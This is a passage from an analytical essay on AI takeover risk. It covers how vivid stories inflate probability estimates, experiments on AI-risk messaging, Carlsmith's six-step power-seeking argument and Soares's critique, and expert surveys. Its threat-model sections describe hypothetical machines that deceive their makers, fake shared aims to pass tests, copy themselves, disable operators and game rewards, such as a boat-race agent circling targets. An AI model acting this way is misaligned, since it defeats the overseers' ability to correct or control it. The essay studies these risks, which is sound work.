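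An invasion and a suspension of relations can't be more likely together than the suspension alone, because both forecasts require the suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the two events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) Adding the invasion had made the forecast seem more than three times as likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

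The effect was smaller for other forecasts. The congress participants put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. In a separate test on 245 Canadian students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

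Tversky and Kahneman think the causal link produces the error. They asked 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Another group was asked about one man having had a heart attack and a different man being over 55, and only 29% made the mistake. People naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a break in relations, and the forecasters may have let that high probability raise their estimate of both events happening.

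A takeover story is a chain of causes and effects, so it can lead readers to make the same mistake. Once a machine in a story has deceived its makers and copied itself to other computers, its next success seems natural. A reader can estimate the probability of the ending given everything before it, and mistake that for the probability of the whole sequence.

Motives have a similar effect. In another of the 1983 experiments, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. When one possible conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When it said he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises the estimate when it is reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious. Instrumental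 goals give the machine in a takeover story this kind of motive. It disables its operators because they could switch it off, and this motive may make the story seem more likely than it is. But detectives look for motives for good reason, so a critic can't dismiss this one just because readers find it persuasive.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the experiment can't show which group's estimates were less accurate. The analysts who read about Poland may have let the story push their estimates too high. Or the others may have failed to think of an invasion, and would have raised their estimates if someone had mentioned it. Tversky and Kahneman themselves describe the California earthquake as a reminder of a possible cause of a flood.

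Their best-known example is Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people rate her as more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that this was largely a misunderstanding of the word "and", which can also join two groups, as in "friends and relatives". *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 1,032 people online. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists, and a less ambiguous wording gave almost the same result. But the effect did not appear for James, the rebellious son of artists, where the average was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists. The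 fallacy is therefore real but depends on the story, and a replication with character sketches only indirectly supports the experiment on forecasters.

### Picturing an outcome

Imagining a single event can also make it seem more likely, even without a chain of causes. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Some participants in each experiment also had to explain the event they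 imagined, which made no further difference.

Carroll's explanation was availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) had described the habit in *Availability*, using experiments on 877 people. They found that ease of recall usually tracked real frequency, which makes it a sensible shortcut that sometimes goes wrong. In one test, people judged whether certain letters appear more often first or third in English words. Most chose first, although the letters were more common in third place. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated this test in 2016 on about 2,900 people and got the same result.

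Carroll's experiments were small, and no direct replication seems to be well known, but later researchers found similar effects. Steven Sherman and colleagues reported in 1985 that people who imagined having the symptoms of a disease rated their chance of catching it higher than people who only read a description did. Imagining the same event repeatedly can strengthen the effect, which is a reason for caution about a plot as familiar as the robot uprising.

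A researcher interviewed for the study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* applied the point to superintelligence. The researcher praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark and said they made the subject very easy to talk about, but added that this did not mean the greatest risk lay there.

### Dangers that people have not pictured

If people judge likelihood by what comes to mind, they will also overlook dangers that don't come to mind. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this with an AI program that helps people write a story imagining their own lives after something has gone wrong. The program asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening, and suggests how to continue as the person types.

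In one experiment with 1,007 people, some used the program to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, with 894 people, some used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert's story on the same general subject or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing the personal story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The average writer felt closer to the danger than about 64% of the readers did. The effect on support for government action was less consistent. Support was 0.54 standard deviations higher than with the expert's story for satellites but only 0.16 higher for science funding, where the gain over unrelated writing was too small to rule out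 chance.

Much of the change in closeness came from people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had very little to do with them, so the program seems to have corrected their neglect of it. But it might also make an imaginary danger feel close, because the method doesn't require the danger to be real. In one of the sample scenarios that Ashkinaze and colleagues provide for the program, gravity stops working.

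Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, studied what people notice rather than how they feel. They used AI models to turn ideas for health products, such as a phone app that monitors mental wellbeing, into five-sentence stories about how each product might help or harm someone. Then 45 participants, most with technical backgrounds, listed a product's possible benefits and harms on a form. One group did this with no preparation, another read the stories first, and a third read the stories and discussed them with AI characters playing experts.

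Zhao and colleagues sorted the answers into 17 kinds of harm. Among people who had no stories, 79.1% of the answers fell into three kinds: damage to health or wellbeing, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. They measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly distributed. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm. Only the discussion group mentioned political harms or violence made easier by technology. One participant said, "I could not think of [risks] really", until the story shifted their attention to things people usually ignore.

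The stories also widened the range of benefits people named, so they didn't simply make readers gloomier. But the study is small, some participants may have repeated harms they had just read about, and no one estimated how likely the harms were. The study is good evidence that stories can help people list more risks, which is how Carpenter and colleagues want to use them.

### Warnings about AI

Several recent experiments used texts about AI catastrophe itself. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles and surveyed them before and after. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. The study had no comparison group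 for this packet, and it worded the questions about safety testing and loss of control differently in the two surveys, which may have affected those results.

Another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the versions used human terms, such as saying that a system "thinks", and the others avoided them. The human terms made little or no difference to most opinions, although critics often complain that such language leads people to see minds in machines. Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's content may matter more than its wording, but they tested only the immediate effect of one reading.

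Hearing a case in person seems to have a larger effect, at least on people who chose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, with the largest increases among people who knew least about the subject. The question was about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", so the answers are not comparable with Hubinger's 10%, which allows for people intervening. The paper notes that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and takes this as a sign that they were updating their beliefs, but it could equally be a sign that they were swayed by the speaker's skill.

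The largest experiments tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of these, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits). The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone.

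The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A later experiment with 4,800 people did not replicate this result. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

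This is strong evidence against a simple version of the charge, that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. But Bender's complaint is partly about where politicians and journalists direct their attention, and a legislature has limited time even if a voter can worry about both. Showing people a few headlines once can't test this effect on attention. It also can't show how much a story changes the probability people assign to a takeover because, as Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge, the question about capability combined how likely a harm was with how bad it would be.

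Some campaigners think talking about extinction is a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They say concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI risk and so has a stake in which messages campaigners choose. If they are right, a story about the end of humanity may make some readers look away and so underestimate the danger.

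None of these studies used a takeover novel or film. A more direct experiment would give one group a full scenario such as *AI 2027* and another group only its ending, then ask both how likely the ending is.

### What it means to find a story convincing

A vivid story can raise an estimate by adding detail or lower it by drawing attention away from other ways the outcome could happen. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to think an outcome more likely if it follows from a series of likely steps than if it could happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. Their example is a careful plan, which would succeed through a series of likely steps but could fail in many unlikely ways. For AI takeover, this bias works in both directions. Readers may overrate a machine's plan to seize control because it is a series of steps. The plan to keep the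 machine under control is also a series of steps, so they may underrate the many odd ways in which that plan could fail.

Finding a story convincing is therefore weak evidence that it will come true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled writer can make 80% of real dangers convincing and 60% of unreal ones. A reader who initially sees a 10% chance that a danger is real should raise that estimate to about 13% if the story is convincing, and lower it to about 5% if it isn't.

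These experiments measure how readers judge risk, so they can't show whether a takeover is possible. Even if every analyst in Istanbul who read about Poland had overestimated the danger, their error would not have changed the Soviet Union's military strength.

### Correcting for the effect

Readers can guard against a story's undue influence by writing down a probability for its ending before they read it. If their estimate rises afterwards, they should be able to name what they learned, such as a route to that ending they had never considered. If the story only added vivid detail, their earlier estimate was better.

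Giving each step its own conditional probability, as the second of the six tests requires, also helps people notice when they are judging the last step as if the earlier steps were certain.

Asking for numbers of cases instead of probabilities reduces the conjunction fallacy. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites one study in which 70% of people made the error when they rated statements from 0 to 100, and another in which 22% did when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked for numbers out of 100 and still found the effect for Linda, but each of their participants saw only one description. Putting the ending and the full story side by side may therefore help.

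Careful thought alone is less reliable. Adults whom Marshall and Meins asked to think aloud made fewer errors about people's characters but no fewer about the odds in a game with poker chips. Showing people the rule can work better. Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 students a correct and an incorrect argument about which of two sequences of dice rolls was more probable, and 76% chose the correct argument. A similar argument about Linda persuaded far fewer people, which suggests the rule is harder to apply when the story is about a character.

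Writing rival stories is another sensible remedy, though there is less direct evidence for it. Carroll's students tended to predict a win for whichever candidate they had pictured winning, so someone who has read a detailed takeover story could write an equally detailed one in which the operators notice the deception and shut the system down. Someone who finds the idea ridiculous could write the most credible takeover story they can. The better-told story may still have more influence, which is another reason to have someone else estimate the probabilities.

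## Arguments that break the takeover into steps with probabilities

Readers who distrust the pull of a good plot can set aside the characters and dates in the takeover ending of *AI 2027*. A few general claims remain: someone builds a machine that is very good at planning, its aims are wrong, people use it anyway, and they can't take back the power it gains. Many other stories rest on the same claims, so a reader can assess the claims without believing plot details such as factories on the icecaps.

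Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) turned these claims into six steps and gave each a probability. Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He lists more than a dozen ways a machine might gain power, such as getting money, copying itself to other computers and making people depend on it, but his argument doesn't require any particular one. Each step covers a class of events, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend for the lines of a risk table.

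### Why a machine might seek power

The six steps depend on the argument from instrumental goals, which Carlsmith applies to machines with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some task that brings power when done well enough, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to show what power would get them, so a machine could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. These machines don't have to be superintelligent, and Carlsmith calls them APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

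For such a machine, the argument goes like this:

1. The machine is pursuing an aim that its designers did not intend.
2. In its situation, more power would help it achieve that aim.
3. Its model of the world is good enough to show this.
4. Its planning takes this into account.
5. By default, it will therefore seek power in ways that its designers did not intend.

Carlsmith treats the conclusion as an empirical prediction, and any of the four assumptions could fail. He gives the example of a machine that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. If the machine doesn't plan, the other town suffers until engineers fix the fault, and the machine does nothing to stop them. If it plans but its goals cover only the next hour, a scheme that succeeds next year doesn't help it. It might also plan well but never consider gaining power, perhaps because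 training had steered it away from such plans. Carlsmith thinks engineers might be able to build such a machine, but he expects the work to be delicate, because the machine would have to keep failing to consider an option it could recognize.

The effort needed to gain power also matters. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return, but Carlsmith points out that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. By the same reasoning, a machine might leave its overseers alone while they could easily catch it, and turn on them once it could win with little effort.

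Some researchers have tried to prove a version of the argument mathematically. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to these attempts and applies them to models by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) and by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Even a sound proof that power helps with most possible aims would not show which aims real machines will have, since developers don't choose them at random. Training that penalises every visible attempt to gain power might make harmless aims much more common in real machines than among all possible aims.

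### Dominance as a human trait

In a 2018 book that Carlsmith quotes, Pinker gives another version of his complaint that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He denies that intelligent agents must become "ruthless conquistadors", and says that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the related objection that the human drive for power comes from an evolutionary history that machines do not share.

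Carlsmith replies that the argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on human behaviour, so it applies equally to a machine that did not evolve.

He takes a stronger version of the objection more seriously. Evolution often favored power-seeking, whereas engineers can deliberately try to train it out of their machines. If that proves easy, a machine might have flawed aims and still never try to take control. Pinker and LeCun would then be right about the outcome, but the support would come from evidence about training rather than from observations about men and women.

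### Whether great intelligence can have foolish aims

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize a different part of the argument. They say the standard case has two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

They argue that "intelligence" changes meaning between the two. A machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, which on their view includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If a word changes meaning partway through an argument, the conclusion doesn't follow.

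This doesn't seem to be a serious flaw, because a machine could presumably outmanoeuvre people through superior planning, hacking and persuasion alone, without reflecting on its goals. Carlsmith defines his machines by what they can do at tasks like these, so he uses one meaning of ability throughout. He also gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing but would not give it the goal of winning.

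The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a related but more serious criticism. It accuses writers of defending the orthogonality thesis, the modest claim that an intelligent machine could in theory have any goal, and then treating hostile goals as likely. Carlsmith accepts that the thesis concerns only what is possible in principle, and that intelligence and good goals might still go together in practice. Estimating the probability of the danger therefore requires evidence about the goals that training produces.

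### The six steps

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Each probability in the table is the chance of that step happening if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
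| Difficulty: systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Takeover: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

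He rounded the result to 5%. This is his estimate of the chance that humanity will permanently lose control of its future to machines by 2070, whether or not it goes extinct. It is therefore not comparable with Hubinger's figure, which is for extinction within a decade.

Carlsmith put the incentives step at 80% to allow for an economy that ran mostly on specialised tools, for tasks such as translation or predicting protein shapes, where a machine with a broad understanding of power would add little. Some readers have mistaken the figure for the chance that anybody would try to build AI agents.

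He had two main reasons for thinking safe systems might be much harder to build. First, developers have to reward something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In a boat-racing game, a program that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle and hit the same ones repeatedly. Second, even a perfect measure doesn't determine what goal the machine learns. Suppose developers train a machine to reach the exits of mazes, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The machine may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody will find out until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

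He still thought this step would more likely than not fail. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, tests should catch many problems, and companies have reason to fear lawsuits and public anger. A machine could pass the tests by pretending to share its makers' aims, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour and expected people to watch for it.

The damage step sets a high bar of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, he thought humanity would more likely than not stop the machines before they took over, perhaps by withdrawing products, passing laws or agreeing on worldwide bans. Nuclear accidents had led countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear plants. He worried more about a world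 in which careful developers sacrifice money or performance and reckless ones overtake them.

Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought much about his 95% probability that a takeover would be a catastrophe. That number depends partly on what the machines would do with the future and partly on what makes a future good, so two people who agree about every fact could still choose different numbers. Without this step, his estimate of the chance of a takeover is 5.4%.

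### How far the answer moves

Changing one or two inputs can change the answer a lot. If Carlsmith had given the difficulty step 80% instead of 40%, the answer would have been about 10%, and if he had also given the takeover step 80%, it would have been about 21%. If he had given both steps 10%, it would have been about 0.3%, or 1 in 300. Nobody has measurements that rule out any of these figures.

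Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps and got answers from about 1% to about 40%. He also said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He called the 5% "highly-unstable" and advised readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new probabilities for the separate steps. Doubling the probability of any one step that started at 40% would have been enough to account for the increase.

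### The effect of a long chain

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number much too low. He blamed what critics call the multi-stage fallacy. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step around 50%, so an argument with n steps will give around 1 in 2ⁿ. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that the number of steps had largely determined it.

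Soares proposed two remedies. People who assume the early steps have happened should treat the later ones as much more likely, because whatever caused the early steps is probably still present. They should also break the case for survival into steps. In his example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. At 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is only 22.5%, so the same kind of moderate guesses now makes disaster look likely.

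In his replies, Carlsmith said that some claims really do require several things to happen. If someone predicts that a man will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him, multiplying the probabilities is the right way to judge the prediction. A claim should be split into as many steps as it contains and no more.

The length of the chain seems to explain little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version of his six-step argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got just under 5%. This is weak evidence, because he knew the longer version's answer and tried to be consistent with it. But Soares also tried both versions, and got 77% from three steps and 69% from six. The longer chain lowered his answer, as he had predicted, but by far less than the difference between his answers and Carlsmith's.

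Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about two steps, difficulty and takeover. Carlsmith gave each a probability of 40%, while Soares gave them 90% and 95%. Using Soares's figures for just those two steps in Carlsmith's calculation raises the result from 5% to 27%.

The disagreement about takeover is partly about whether a smaller disaster would come first and whether people would act on it. Soares thought few machines would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale would probably never come. If one did, he expected people to make little use of it. He called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and bet that governments still would not stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear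 accidents. If a machine crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he expected research bans and even threats to bomb other countries' computing centres. Soares granted that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it very unlikely that a machine would be able to cause it without also being able to kill everyone.

### Rapid self-improvement

Soares's doubts about warnings depend on machines passing quickly from harmless to unstoppable. The best-known reason for expecting this is the idea that machines able to improve themselves will soon be many times more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that this idea rests on assumptions about growth that its leading defenders have not supported well enough. Good's three steps also rest on assumptions about growth that need better support.

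The objection is weaker against Carlsmith, who says he puts less weight than other writers on self-improvement or on one machine dominating the world. If progress is slow, his argument still holds, but with a lower probability, because people would have more time to learn from accidents. Cutting the takeover step from 40% to 10%, for example, would lower his original total to about 1.3%.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between Thorstad's and Good's. It calls the most extreme versions of rapid growth highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' abilities in ways that matter for safety. Such a change would leave people less time to react, even without anything like Good's intelligence explosion.

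### Three popular objections

Most critics of the takeover story do not write in philosophy journals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rewrites three of them as premises and conclusions. It finds all three too weak to justify giving the risk less attention. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue.

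Like Hoes and Gilardi, Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the rush of investment than fear of extinction, and noted that politicians had kept passing laws on present problems such as deepfakes. Even if the distraction argument were sound, it would not affect any of Carlsmith's six probabilities.

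According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human faults such as greed, carelessness and believing the hype. On this view, society already has good reasons to correct those faults, so it needn't spend much on studying takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender could call that a failure of foresight, and so a human fault. But then every accident with any technology would come from human frailty. The argument wouldn't show which faults to correct, and finding that out might require studying takeovers.

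The checkpoints argument, that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine before it can do the most harm, is the most relevant to Carlsmith's calculation. Pinker gave the shortest version when he wrote of an all-powerful doomsday computer, "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres until the whole economy ran without human labour, so it would have reason to keep people alive. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

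Swoboda and colleagues think there would be little chance of stopping a superintelligence once it existed, because it could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, copy itself to many places and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. They see more promise in never building it, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. In 2025, they pointed out that no leading AI company had joined the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause. That is fair evidence about voluntary pauses without an emergency, but it doesn't show how companies would behave after a serious accident.

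Their answer about the later chances comes largely from the definition of superintelligence. A machine that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion will probably get round whatever they try. Thorstad questions whether such a machine will appear suddenly. If abilities grow gradually, people will meet many weaker machines that they can still switch off. Carlsmith's chain already includes these chances to intervene in its middle steps, and his original figures for those steps bring the risk down from 52% to about 5%.

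### The premises in 2026

Carlsmith published his figures in April 2021, and some of his doubts are now out of date. He gave the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a system that could plan but knew nothing of the wider world, and he could not tell whether a text generator like GPT-3 planned at all. Five years later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out plans on real computer networks.

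This mostly settles the question about incentives. Companies have found that systems which plan and act are useful, and they compete to sell them, so the 20% probability that Carlsmith left for a world of specialised tools now looks too high. Feasibility is less settled, because his definition requires a system to outperform the best humans and almost fully automate a task such as hacking or research, and people could argue about whether the strongest systems of 2026 do that. But his 65% probability that such systems will be feasible by 2070 looks too low for something that may be so close.

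Treating both steps as certain and keeping the other probabilities unchanged raises the original estimate from 5.1% to 9.9%. The increase comes entirely from knowing that people can build such machines and want to, so it is not evidence about whether they can control them.

An early arrival also affects the difficulty step. When Carlsmith gave that step 40%, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on the problem. Developers who build APS systems in the 2020s will have had only a few of those years. Soares likewise said he would give humanity much better odds if such machines arrived after 2070. But Carlsmith also expected developers to learn a great deal from years of work with real systems, and they can now do that work. Experiments on AI models can partly show whether they are learning fast enough.

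The later steps remain untested. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning of the kind Carlsmith expected, but it caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. Nobody has had to take back power from an AI that was resisting cleverly and on a large scale, so his 40% estimate for the takeover step is as much a guess as it was in 2021.

### Steps and numbers from one author

Unlike Hubinger's post, Carlsmith's argument meets most of the six tests at least in part. Carlsmith explains why each step might follow from the one before, although his mechanisms are too general to satisfy Xing. He gives every step a conditional probability and reports a range for the total. The outcome and the date are clear, but he concedes that he didn't word the steps precisely enough for a prediction market to settle them.

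Carlsmith's argument also allows that the process could stop before a takeover, and that a takeover could happen without all six steps, for example if someone built such a machine out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for those other routes, which may be too little, since he can't know how many he has missed.

He is less specific about what would lower his estimate. He says it would be great news for safety if developers could easily train APS systems that never seek power, even when their aims are otherwise flawed. But he doesn't say which experiments would convince him of this, or how far his figure for difficulty would fall.

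The weakest point is the source of the numbers. Carlsmith derived none of them from a record of similar events, and he warns that his friends and colleagues were mostly people who already worried about AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help shape the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than was typical there, but he acknowledged that the company's shares and salaries could influence people's judgement.

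Soares provided the outside assessment that the sixth test requires, and his estimate from the same six steps was more than thirteen times as high. Part of the gap may come from his broader definition of a dangerous machine. He also leads an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, so he is not the detached underwriter Carpenter and colleagues had in mind. Neither man has a record of forecasting machines like these that readers could use to decide whose judgement to trust.

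## Expert estimates and the worldviews behind them

Carlsmith and Soares are only two people, so their disagreement doesn't show what informed people generally believe. Researchers have therefore questioned larger groups through surveys, forecasting tournaments and structured debates. In a survey, many experts each answer once, often within minutes. In a tournament, participants answer a long list of questions, argue with each other, revise their answers and earn rewards for accuracy. In a structured debate, a few people who disagree spend weeks trying to find out why.

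People often call the resulting number p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses that run from 0% (LeCun) through about 50% (Hinton and Christiano) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Averaging these would make little sense, because these people were not all answering the same question. Christiano, for example, wrote in 2023 that he saw a 46% chance of humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 22% chance of an AI takeover.

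Organisers normally score a forecast once they know the outcome. Under the Brier score, a common rule, they write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast and square the difference. Someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and low scores over hundreds of questions are a sign of skill. Nobody can build up such a record by forecasting extinction, and each year of survival gives little evidence of who is the better forecaster. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave extinction a 20% chance by 2100 and spread the risk evenly over the years. That person would have been about 98% confident that humanity would survive to the end of 2030. Someone who put the whole risk at 0.1% would have been almost certain of it, so the two would score almost the same if humanity survives until then.

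### Results from 2022 and 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited specialists in AI and other dangers, along with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting mostly political events a year or two ahead. These were the median estimates for AI by 2100, where a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

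| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts also estimated higher risks than superforecasters did from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so part of the difference may be that specialists generally worry more. But the difference was much larger for AI. The organisers rewarded participants for writing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

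For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was about 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

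The estimates also depended on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asked separate groups of respondents different questions about AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% when the question covered any advance in AI, and 10% when it covered only people's inability to control advanced AI. The second danger is part of the first, so this looks like the conjunction fallacy again. The 10% figure comes closest to an estimate of takeover risk, and a critic can fairly say that naming the cause inflated it.

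AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another round of the survey in 2024. The researchers answered it that December, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. By then the answers were nearly two years old, and opinion about AI has changed a lot in less time.

### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A year earlier, the two dates had been 2060 and 2164. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Most of the 69-year gap in the 2023 forecasts must therefore come from how people react to the two descriptions.

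The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters ("superforecasters") every month. In April and May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do and don't estimate how likely it would be to take control.

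Organisers can score forecasts of what a panel will agree on, but such forecasts can mislead readers. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of that scenario. But a panellist who is sure that progress will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after complaints, in which the blogger titotal seems to have played an important part.

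### Twenty-two people argue for eight weeks

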